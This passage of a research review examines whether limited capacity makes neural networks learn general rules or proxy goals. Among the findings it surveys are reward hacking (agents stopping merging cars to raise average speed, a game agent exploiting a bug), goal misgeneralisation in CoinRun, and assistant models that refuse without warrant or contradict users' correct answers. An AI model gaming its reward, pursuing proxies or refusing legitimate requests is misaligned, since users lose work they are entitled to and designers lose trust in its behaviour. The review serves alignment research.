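The larger networks scored 98% because they got every problem right except the withheld ones. The smallest network solved the withheld problems too but could not learn the capitals. The pattern held when Barron and White gave all the networks the same regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), and also when they trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000.

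This is the predicted pattern, though it rests on four problems involving a single pair of digits. The way the smallest network was chosen and scored also favored it. Barron and White increased the width until a network learned the arithmetic task, and they reported each network's best score from evaluations every 250 steps, which included the withheld problems. The 40 out of 40 is therefore the network's best score during training and may not be its final one. The larger networks were scored the same way and never reached 40, although n28 got a couple of the withheld additions right early on and later got them wrong. The six-layer network also trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, so the last row differs in more than size.

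The rule the smallest network found was not arithmetic. Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, and it answered 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions correctly. They describe the result as narrow extrapolation within the training domain. The network had never been given a two-digit input, so its training would not have taught it how to read one.

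A third experiment is harder to reconcile with their explanation. Barron and White trained networks on the sums and the capitals together, which leaves less room for each. If lack of room forces a network to find a rule, training on both should have made n28 more likely to find one. n28 was short of capacity, since its score on the capitals fell to 87.6%, yet it solved none of the withheld problems. The smallest network dropped to 31.2% on addition and 39.4% on subtraction, and it also solved none of the withheld problems. Evidently, a network that is short of room can do badly without finding a rule.

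Storage may not have been what limited the smallest network, either. In the arithmetic experiment, it could hold roughly 2,900 bits if it stored 2 bits per parameter, the rate researchers measured in much larger models. The answers to 196 problems take about 830 bits if each is one of 19 possibilities. By that estimate, the network could have memorised them all, so either the rate does not hold for such small networks or training could not make use of the space. Its poor memory for capitals is consistent with both explanations.

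### Remembering tasks or learning the method

A more systematic line of work varies both the number of tasks and the size of the network. It uses in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers prompts of up to 16 examples. Each example paired eight numbers with a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The model had to infer the hidden weights well enough to predict the next sum, and each set of weights counted as one task.

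A model can succeed at this in two ways. It can remember the sets of weights that occurred in training, check which of them fit the examples in the prompt, and average those. This is the best possible strategy on the training tasks but does badly on new ones. Or it can estimate the weights from the examples alone by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is slightly worse on the training tasks but works for any task of this kind.

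Raventós and colleagues found that whether their eight-layer model remembered its training tasks or learned a general method depended on the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved as if it remembered them. As the number grew, it moved towards the general method, ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more training data from the same tasks moved the model towards remembering them. Above it, more data from the same tasks moved the model towards ridge regression, even though remembering would still have scored better in training.

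Raventós and colleagues report that adding layers or widening the network's internal representations raised the number of tasks a model needed before it stopped relying on memory, as the argument for small models predicts. A four-layer model with half the width needed about 2,900 tasks, and the larger model needed roughly six to eleven times as many. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the number of tasks needed.

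Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula and tested it on three kinds of task. One was a regression task like the one above, and another was a classification task. In the simplest, the model observes coloured balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the next colour. It can recall the urns from training and work out which one this probably is, or it can count the colours drawn so far. Wurgaft and colleagues model the odds between the two strategies as

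log(odds of memorising) = γ · t^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here t is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average training losses, or prediction errors, of the general and memorising strategies. K_G and K_M are their description lengths, estimated by running ordinary compression software on the code and data each strategy needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to a network's behaviour.

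The first term is the evidence for memorising. It grows with training, because a network that memorises the tasks predicts the training data better. The second term is a fixed penalty for complexity, which is larger when there are more tasks to memorise. Early in training the penalty outweighs the evidence, and the network uses the general method. Later the evidence outweighs the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. If α were 0.5, doubling the gap in complexity would quadruple the time until the switch.

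With only those three fitted constants, the formula reproduces the networks' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in the regression task across many variations in width, prompt length and task dimension. Unlike the similar formula of Marty and colleagues, this one accounts for the network's size, through β. As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks, β fell and the networks memorised more, as the formula predicts. Even a small change in β can have a large effect. If memorising takes 10,000 bits and the general method 1,000, lowering β from 0.8 to 0.6 shrinks the gap K_M^β − K_G^β from about 1,330 to about 190.

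Wurgaft and colleagues suggest only the "possibility" that larger models penalise complexity less. β is estimated by fitting the networks' behaviour, so it describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it. The researchers also assume that compressed file size reflects what is complex for a transformer, which they call a crucial limitation.

Their results nevertheless count against the claim that limited capacity forces networks to learn general rules. Many of the networks used the general method first and memorised the tasks later, so they had enough capacity to memorise them all along. A bias towards simple solutions can explain why these networks generalised first, but a lack of capacity can't. That bias weakens as networks get wider, but it doesn't disappear once they are wide enough to store the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens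 when there are very many tasks. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorisation even then, so a general method may look permanent partly because training stopped early.

### What researchers have found inside networks

All of these experiments infer a model's strategy from its behaviour. Researchers have also examined the computations inside models and found that these do not vary with model size in a simple way.

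In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how language models with billions of parameters do arithmetic. They traced most of the models' accuracy to a sparse set of neurons that each implement a simple heuristic. For example, a neuron might respond when a number in the problem falls within a certain range and raise the probability of the corresponding answers. No single heuristic is reliable, but together they usually produce the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor run a general algorithm. This would fit Shah's position, since addition has a very short general algorithm and these large models apparently do well without it.

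Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) dispute that picture in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied some of the same models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that encodes both a number's size and its position in several repeating cycles. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their rotations, which is much closer to a single general method. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because neurons that each compute part of a rotation could look like separate heuristics when examined one at a time.

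A much smaller network provides the clearest example of a general algorithm. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network learned to convert each number into a rotation, combine the rotations and convert the result back into a number. Limited capacity did not force it to learn this algorithm, since it had room to memorise its training examples and did so first. The general algorithm developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. A penalty on large parameters then removed those answers, which had become redundant.

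This network memorised first and then learned a rule, while the networks that Wurgaft and colleagues studied did the reverse. The difference probably comes from how well the rule scores on the training data. In modular addition, the rule gets every training example right, so memorising has no lasting advantage and the pressure for simplicity eventually favours the rule. In the urn task, memorising predicts the training data better than the rule does, and with enough training that advantage outweighs its complexity. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues fits the outcome in both cases, since its first term vanishes when the two losses are equal. It does not explain why the modular network memorised first, which may be because gradient descent can reach that solution more quickly.

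The best evidence on whether networks learn to search comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, without its usual tree search. In a selection of difficult positions, they could predict from the network's internal activity which move it would favour two turns later, with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the square of that future move also disrupted the network's choice of its current move far more than interfering elsewhere. The network seems to consider at least some consequences of its moves, as Hubinger and colleagues had suspected of AlphaZero's. But looking a few moves ahead in selected positions is much less than a full tree search, and the network could still rely on a great many heuristics as well.

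The online post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects this kind of mixture and says researchers should look for "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities". It also expects search to improve gradually as models become more powerful, whereas Shah expected larger networks to need it less. Researchers can't settle this disagreement by studying one network. They would need to compare look-ahead in chess networks of several sizes with the same training.

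### A general skill can serve the wrong goal

The experiments compare a general method with memorisation, which takes an unusual amount of capacity because its description grows with every new task. A proxy goal does not grow this way because it is itself a general rule. In the red-door maze, adding more training mazes lengthens a list of memorised routes but not the rule "reach something red". Enough mazes would therefore force a small network to give up its memorised routes and learn to navigate, and it could then use that ability to reach red objects in mazes it has never encountered.

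Both this argument and the argument for proxies assume that limited capacity favours whatever has the shorter description, so they conflict less than they seem to. The maze solver is shorter than the list of turns, and in the invented bit-budget example the proxy was shorter than the intended goal. A small model might be consistent with both arguments if it learned a general skill together with a goal that has a short description.

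The result would be goal misgeneralisation. None of the experiments on sums, urns or regression could have detected it, because the general rule in each was the intended one, and the researchers never gave the networks a second general rule that scored equally well in training.

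## Why small game-playing agents learn proxy goals

In experiments with game-playing agents, researchers can build a game in which two general rules earn the same reward, train an agent on it, and then change the game so that the rules lead to different actions. If limited capacity produces proxies, agents that learned the wrong rule should have done so because their networks were too small to learn the right one.

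### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, first posted in 2021, on the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. The researchers altered the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In all of these levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same actions.

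They then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that can't perceive the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so they worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior. They report these failure rates only in a graph, without exact numbers.

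Agents ran past the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and higher percentages helped more. These agents had the same kind of network as the first agent, so that network had enough capacity to pursue the coin as well as run and jump. The original training contained no level in which running to the end meant missing the coin.

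The 2% result rules out one version of the capacity argument, that this network was too small to learn the intended goal. A larger network might still have pursued the coin without the extra levels, but Langosco and colleagues did not vary network size, and the later studies described below report no such test either.

The 100,000 levels varied in almost every respect except the position of the coin, which was always at the end. The agent learned a general way of getting through levels from this variety, but it had no way to tell whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

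A further test showed that one network can contain two different proxies. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In this agent, both used the same image-processing layers. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. It would have stopped at the wall if it had learned the same proxy as the critic. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", although both were trained on the same levels and rewards.

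Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn these proxies instead of the coin because training favours proxies that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Their game of keys and chests illustrates the second possibility. The agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which appear in a corner of the screen.

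They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computation often score better on the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. This is close to the capacity argument and might apply to the keys, but it doesn't explain CoinRun, where the 2% result shows that the network could pursue the coin directly.

Chance also plays a part. Among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, the random seed alone changed whether an agent preferred colour or shape.

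### Finding the levels that separate the goals

In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of training levels to distinguish the goal from the proxy, but some other games need more. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold more systematically in three gridworld games, using a network based on the same design. In the first game, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, but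 only about 1% in the dish game.

Ordinary training picks levels at random, so a type that makes up 0.1% of levels gets about 0.1% of the practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to give such levels more weight without knowing what the proxy is. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner may have too little regret on average for training to correct, but its regret can be close to the maximum in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A separate algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them. Once the mouse goes to the cheese wherever it is, its regret on those levels is no longer high, and the adversary switches to others.

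The formal objective is to minimise regret on the worst mixture of levels the adversary could choose. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including one of only distinguishing levels. A policy that always goes to the corner can't meet that condition, however rare those levels are.

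Real training only approximates this, and the results depended on the adversary. The simpler adversary stores the highest-regret levels it has found. A more flexible one also makes small changes to stored levels, so it can produce more levels of a rare kind. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing, the mouse learned to go to the cheese with every version of the adversary, but not with ordinary training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the flexible adversary the best possible score for each level, it succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

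Outside such small games, nobody knows the best possible score, so the practical substitute is the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. This worked badly in keys and chests because an agent seldom does well by luck in a level with only three chests. Its best score so far is then low, which makes the estimated regret low too, and the adversary skips the levels the agent needs to train on. With this estimate, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. Some agents that had mostly learned to go to the cheese still failed to collect it in certain positions.

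An adversary that only collects and copies levels can't produce more of a kind of level that never occurs. One variant avoided this limit because it could move the cheese anywhere, and it worked even when the original supply had no distinguishing levels. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels it finds, so it doesn't protect against misspecified rewards.

In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, but the extra training helped less as that share fell. This fits the idea that a rare error persists when it reduces average reward too little for training to remove it, and longer training can remove rarer errors without any change to the network.

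The other test changed how easy the dish was to perceive. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the position of the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the position of the dish. The extra copies added no information, but they made agents under ordinary training much more likely to pursue the dish. With a single grid for each object, the agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made the dish easier to learn, but they didn't change how complicated either goal was, so a lack of capacity for the intended goal can't explain the difference.

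### Preferences that outlast their training

The most detailed evidence on what agents learn comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, in which Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 298 agents in 8×8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object in one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross, so there were twelve possible goals. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

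Twelve agents trained on one goal each, for three million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for another three million steps on a second goal, which gave 96 more. The remaining agents came from 190 further training pipelines that added distractors, objects that earn nothing. (The paper could be read as including the first 108 agents in the 190, but then the total would not come to 298.)

Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes with two objects each and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach, and ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic.

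They were fairly coherent, in the sense that a single score per object predicted most of them. The probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a red cross scores 1 point more than a blue ring, and the ring 1 point more than a black plus. The agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, and the cross over the plus 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring, the ring to the plus and the plus to the cross. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores gave the correct preference in 89.73% of cases.

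The scores show only a behavioural objective, because a network that responds to each colour and shape with a fixed strength, without representing any outcome, would fit them very well.

Shape usually had more influence than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred other red objects to other diamonds by a wide margin. Of the colours, black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, colour had influenced the agent more than shape, so neither feature is easier to learn in general. Which one has more influence seems to depend on the particular shapes, how the game draws them, and the network.

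An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. This is another case of underdetermination, since the mazes in the second stage contained no blue diamonds and an agent lost no reward by still preferring them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also affected what the agent learned from the second. Agents trained on a red object and then on red crosses came to value red more, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses did. An agent that already goes to red things will reach a red cross without knowing anything about crosses. In some of these cases, the reward did not drop when the goal changed, so training had little to correct.

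### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young developed a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.
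2. Summarise the agent by ten numbers w. The value it gives an object is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S determines how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Turn values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)). The 1 represents reaching neither.
4. Start all agents with the same w and simulate the first stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps to increase J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) is its entropy, which is highest when p is one half. The number τ determines how far short of certainty the agent stops.
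5. If there is a second stage, continue from the resulting w with the second goal.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value to bring them closer, and simulate again.

The adjustment leaves 57 fitted numbers, 55 of them in S, and all 298 agents share them.

For mazes without a distractor, each step in the fourth stage of this procedure moves w in proportion to

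(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

where v is the value of the goal. The first factor shrinks as v rises and reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning then stops. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this happens at a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. If earlier training has already given the new goal part of that value, the second stage only has to supply the rest.

The fitted matrix shows how this works for red crosses and red diamonds. The values below are fractions of 1/τ. They simplify the fitted model slightly by assuming that w starts at zero and that each stage continues until learning stops.

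| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The values of red and cross add up to 1 in the first and third rows because the agent has just finished learning to reach red crosses. Most of that value comes from the shape in the first row and from the colour in the third. In the third row, diamonds also keep almost all the value they had before the second stage. Reversing the order raises the value of crosses from 0.25 to 0.58.

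Brown and Young's method predicts the agents' choices well but could be improved. They measure error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The error is 0.368 when all outcomes are treated as equally likely, 0.151 with their method, and 0.092 when a separate score is fitted for every object and every agent, which takes 7,152 numbers. The method also works on kinds of training it was not fitted to. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of the equal-odds guess.

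The error rises from 0.151 to 0.204 when the model uses only the last stage of training, but just to 0.153 when it uses both stages and ignores their order. So it matters a good deal which goals an agent has trained on, but their order matters little on average. Brown and Young do find strong effects of order when the two goals share a feature, and they suggest that their model may not fully capture these effects.

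They trained each agent with only one random seed. The seed made a large difference for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so some of the differences between individual agents here could be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents also used the same network design and training algorithm, and a different network might learn other features more easily.

### What is left for capacity to explain

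Underdetermination is the best-supported cause, because when researchers changed it directly, the agents' goals changed too. It explains why agents could learn a proxy in all these games, but not which proxy they learn. The dish experiment, also a direct intervention, shows that ease of learning can determine which one. Training history also has an effect, though the evidence that training order in the narrow sense matters is mixed.

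In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the same kind of network learned the intended goal once the training levels separated it from the proxy. The goal was therefore within the network's capacity, even if capacity includes what training can find, as a defender of the capacity argument might say. The original levels rewarded pursuing the intended goal little or no more than pursuing the proxy.

Brown and Young's distractors suggest how a single object can give an agent a reason to rely on the goal's shape rather than its colour. If a maze contains a red cross as the goal and a red diamond as a distractor, an agent that goes to anything red will waste steps on the diamond. In their simulation, the distractor pushes the agent away from red and diamond, while the goal pulls it towards red and cross. The two effects on red largely cancel, so the cross shape gains most of the value.

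Network size could still matter by changing which features are easiest to learn. Testing this would require training networks of several sizes on the same CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the end, and then moving the coin.

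## Whether larger models drop a proxy or exploit it

The effect of making a model larger should depend on how training rewards the proxy. If every door in the training mazes is red, or the coin is always at the end of the level as in CoinRun, a larger model should be more competent, but training shouldn't push it toward a different goal.

Suppose instead that one training maze in a hundred has a blue door. An agent that goes to red things now loses a little reward, and a larger network has two ways to recover it. It could learn to recognise doors and drop the proxy, or it could keep going to red things and memorise what to do in the few mazes with blue doors. With the second solution, it would still fail in a new maze with a blue door. Extra capacity makes both solutions easier, so the capacity argument alone doesn't predict which one training will produce.

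The reward can also favour the proxy. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the agent for touching anything red, and some mazes contain a red vase that is closer than the door. These mazes are distinguishing cases, but the sensor rewards the wrong goal in them. A larger model that is better at earning reward should go to the vase more reliably. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) predicts the same for language models, because powerful models search harder and reach situations where the reward poorly reflects what the designers want.

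### Waterbirds on land

The best-known tests of rare distinguishing cases used image classifiers, which learn rules for labelling images rather than goals in the stricter senses. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right label but doesn't determine it. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers group the images by label and background, and report the error for the group where the network does worst.

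Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger networks did worse on the rare groups. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images exceeded 60%. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% for every classifier large enough to fit all the training images. Average error fell as size increased in both tasks.

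The large networks classified the rare training images correctly but often failed on new images of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that these networks relied on the spurious feature and memorised the exceptions. If a bird's appearance is a noisier clue than its background, a network that relies on appearance has to memorise all the images throughout the data that it would otherwise get wrong, while a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the exceptions.

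Their simulations support this account. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the spurious correlation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. Larger models did worse only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was informative enough. When the groups were the same size, or the spurious feature contained no information, large models did best.

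Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached the more favourable conclusion that size helped or made no difference. They trained several families of image networks and versions of the language model BERT in different widths and depths. Among networks pretrained on other images, one with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained versions of BERT also did better at judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a task in which words like "never" are the spurious feature. Size had little effect on the two tasks with celebrity photographs, or on networks that started from random parameters.

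Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams weighted the rare images. Sagawa and colleagues gave each of the four groups of images equal weight in training. The 56 images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but received 25% of the weight, so each counted about 21 times as much as it otherwise would. A small network can't memorise them all, so it has to learn something about birds to avoid a large penalty, whereas a large network can memorise them.

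Pham and colleagues counted every image once, as ordinary training does. Getting all the waterbirds on land wrong then lowers a network's training accuracy by only 1.2%, so training does little to stop a small network from relying on the background. Sagawa and colleagues also found that without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. The weighting was why their small networks did well, but most of its benefit disappeared in their large networks.

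Even where size helped, the results were poor. Pham and colleagues report that ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on blond hair. They compare this with earlier results of 84.6% and 88.3% for a method that directly minimises the loss in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding most of the common images also helped. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. In both cases, changing how often training penalised the proxy made a large difference.

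In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested newer pretrained networks on four datasets. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only when the labels were appropriately balanced, for example with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. When the labels were balanced by repeating images with the scarcer label, or by giving those images more weight, worst-group accuracy improved at first but collapsed as training went on. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the few rare images, which is close to Sagawa and colleagues' explanation.

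### Spurious features in large language models

Some evidence suggests that the smallest language models rely most on spurious features. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) measured how strongly a model's predictions about one attribute correlated with its predictions about another. Unrelated attributes, such as hobby and mother, were much more strongly correlated in GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model tested, than in larger models. But a model with 3 billion parameters behaved much like one with 8 billion, so the benefit of size may level off quickly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as answer length.

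Other experiments show no consistent benefit. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on data containing spurious features. These are the accuracies on one instruction-following task when 90% of the training data contained the spurious feature:

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
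| Imitating example answers | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| KTO, which learns from ratings | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| DPO, which learns from comparisons | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

Accuracy rose slightly with model size under DPO, fell slightly under imitation, and showed no clear trend under KTO. When only 10% of the data contained the spurious feature, the rise under DPO was somewhat clearer, from 37.4% to 42.4%. On a second task, however, the smallest model scored 34.0% with DPO, while the other two scored close to zero.

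Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 kinds of spurious correlation and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these correlations. Extra training on artificial examples made the models more robust to kinds of correlation not included in that training, but worsened their overall performance.

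Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, study spurious features that come from post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

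Murray and colleagues point out that such data show when a behaviour is appropriate but seldom show where it should stop. The data therefore contain few distinguishing cases, and perhaps none for some behaviours. In Tülu 3, a family of models with public training data, the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned unintended correlations. The smallest overfitted most consistently, but there was no clear pattern with size. The problem persisted despite a fifty-fold increase in parameters, which is what one would expect if missing data is the cause. Murray and colleagues could often trace a failure to a particular pattern in the training data, and in many cases the later stage of reinforcement learning had not removed the failure.

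They also built an automated search for such failures and ran it on commercial models. Of the outputs it found for Claude Opus 4.5, 1% were unwarranted refusals, compared with 100% for the Haiku and Sonnet models of the same generation. But when they searched for answers that ignored a user's distress, Haiku did best, at 12%, compared with 39% for Opus and 91% for Sonnet. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. They are also not a clean comparison of sizes, because the models may have been trained differently.

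### Larger agents with the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the reward itself favours the proxy. They trained agents on a "proxy reward" and compared it with the "true reward", which measures what designers want. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got less true reward.

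In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that need to merge onto a highway where the other cars drive like humans. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars while slowing the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

A made-up example shows why this raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 28 metres per second, so the average is 28. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 30 and it drives at 0, so the average is about 28.6. Staying put therefore earns a higher reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

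Such changes were often abrupt. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a threshold at which the agent switches to a qualitatively different strategy, the proxy reward rises quickly, and the true reward drops sharply. They found phase transitions in four of the nine cases. A gradual increase in ability might produce such a jump because there are few strategies between the old one and the new one. For example, a car either merges or it doesn't. Tests on smaller agents may therefore give designers no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did poorly on at least one task.

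The larger networks probably succeeded because training could find the strategy more easily in them. The strategy probably did not need the extra storage, since keeping a car still is a simple policy. All these networks were tiny by current standards. In the merging task, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units.

Larger agents did not always do worse. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, because passing checkpoints also earns points. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe. In the pandemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure only because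 the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a problem.

### Policy size and reward-model size

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a language model's size had almost no effect when they trained it against an imperfect reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model, or policy, to score well on it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimised a policy against one of these smaller models, the policy's gold score rose and then fell, which they call over-optimisation.

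One way to optimise a policy is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the errors of the reward model reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, the policy can move twice as far before its gold score starts to fall, and the peak is twice as high. In their experiments, β fell as the reward model grew.

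They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started with a better gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. Extra capacity therefore helped the reward model, which had to learn what the judge preferred, but in the policy it made little difference to over-optimisation.

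This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' results, but the experiments differ. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, one five times the other. Both policies had also learned a great deal from text before they were trained against the reward model, while the agents in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks had to learn their skills from the proxy reward. One of Gao and colleagues' hypotheses is that a larger policy models human demonstrations better but doesn't optimise any harder. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

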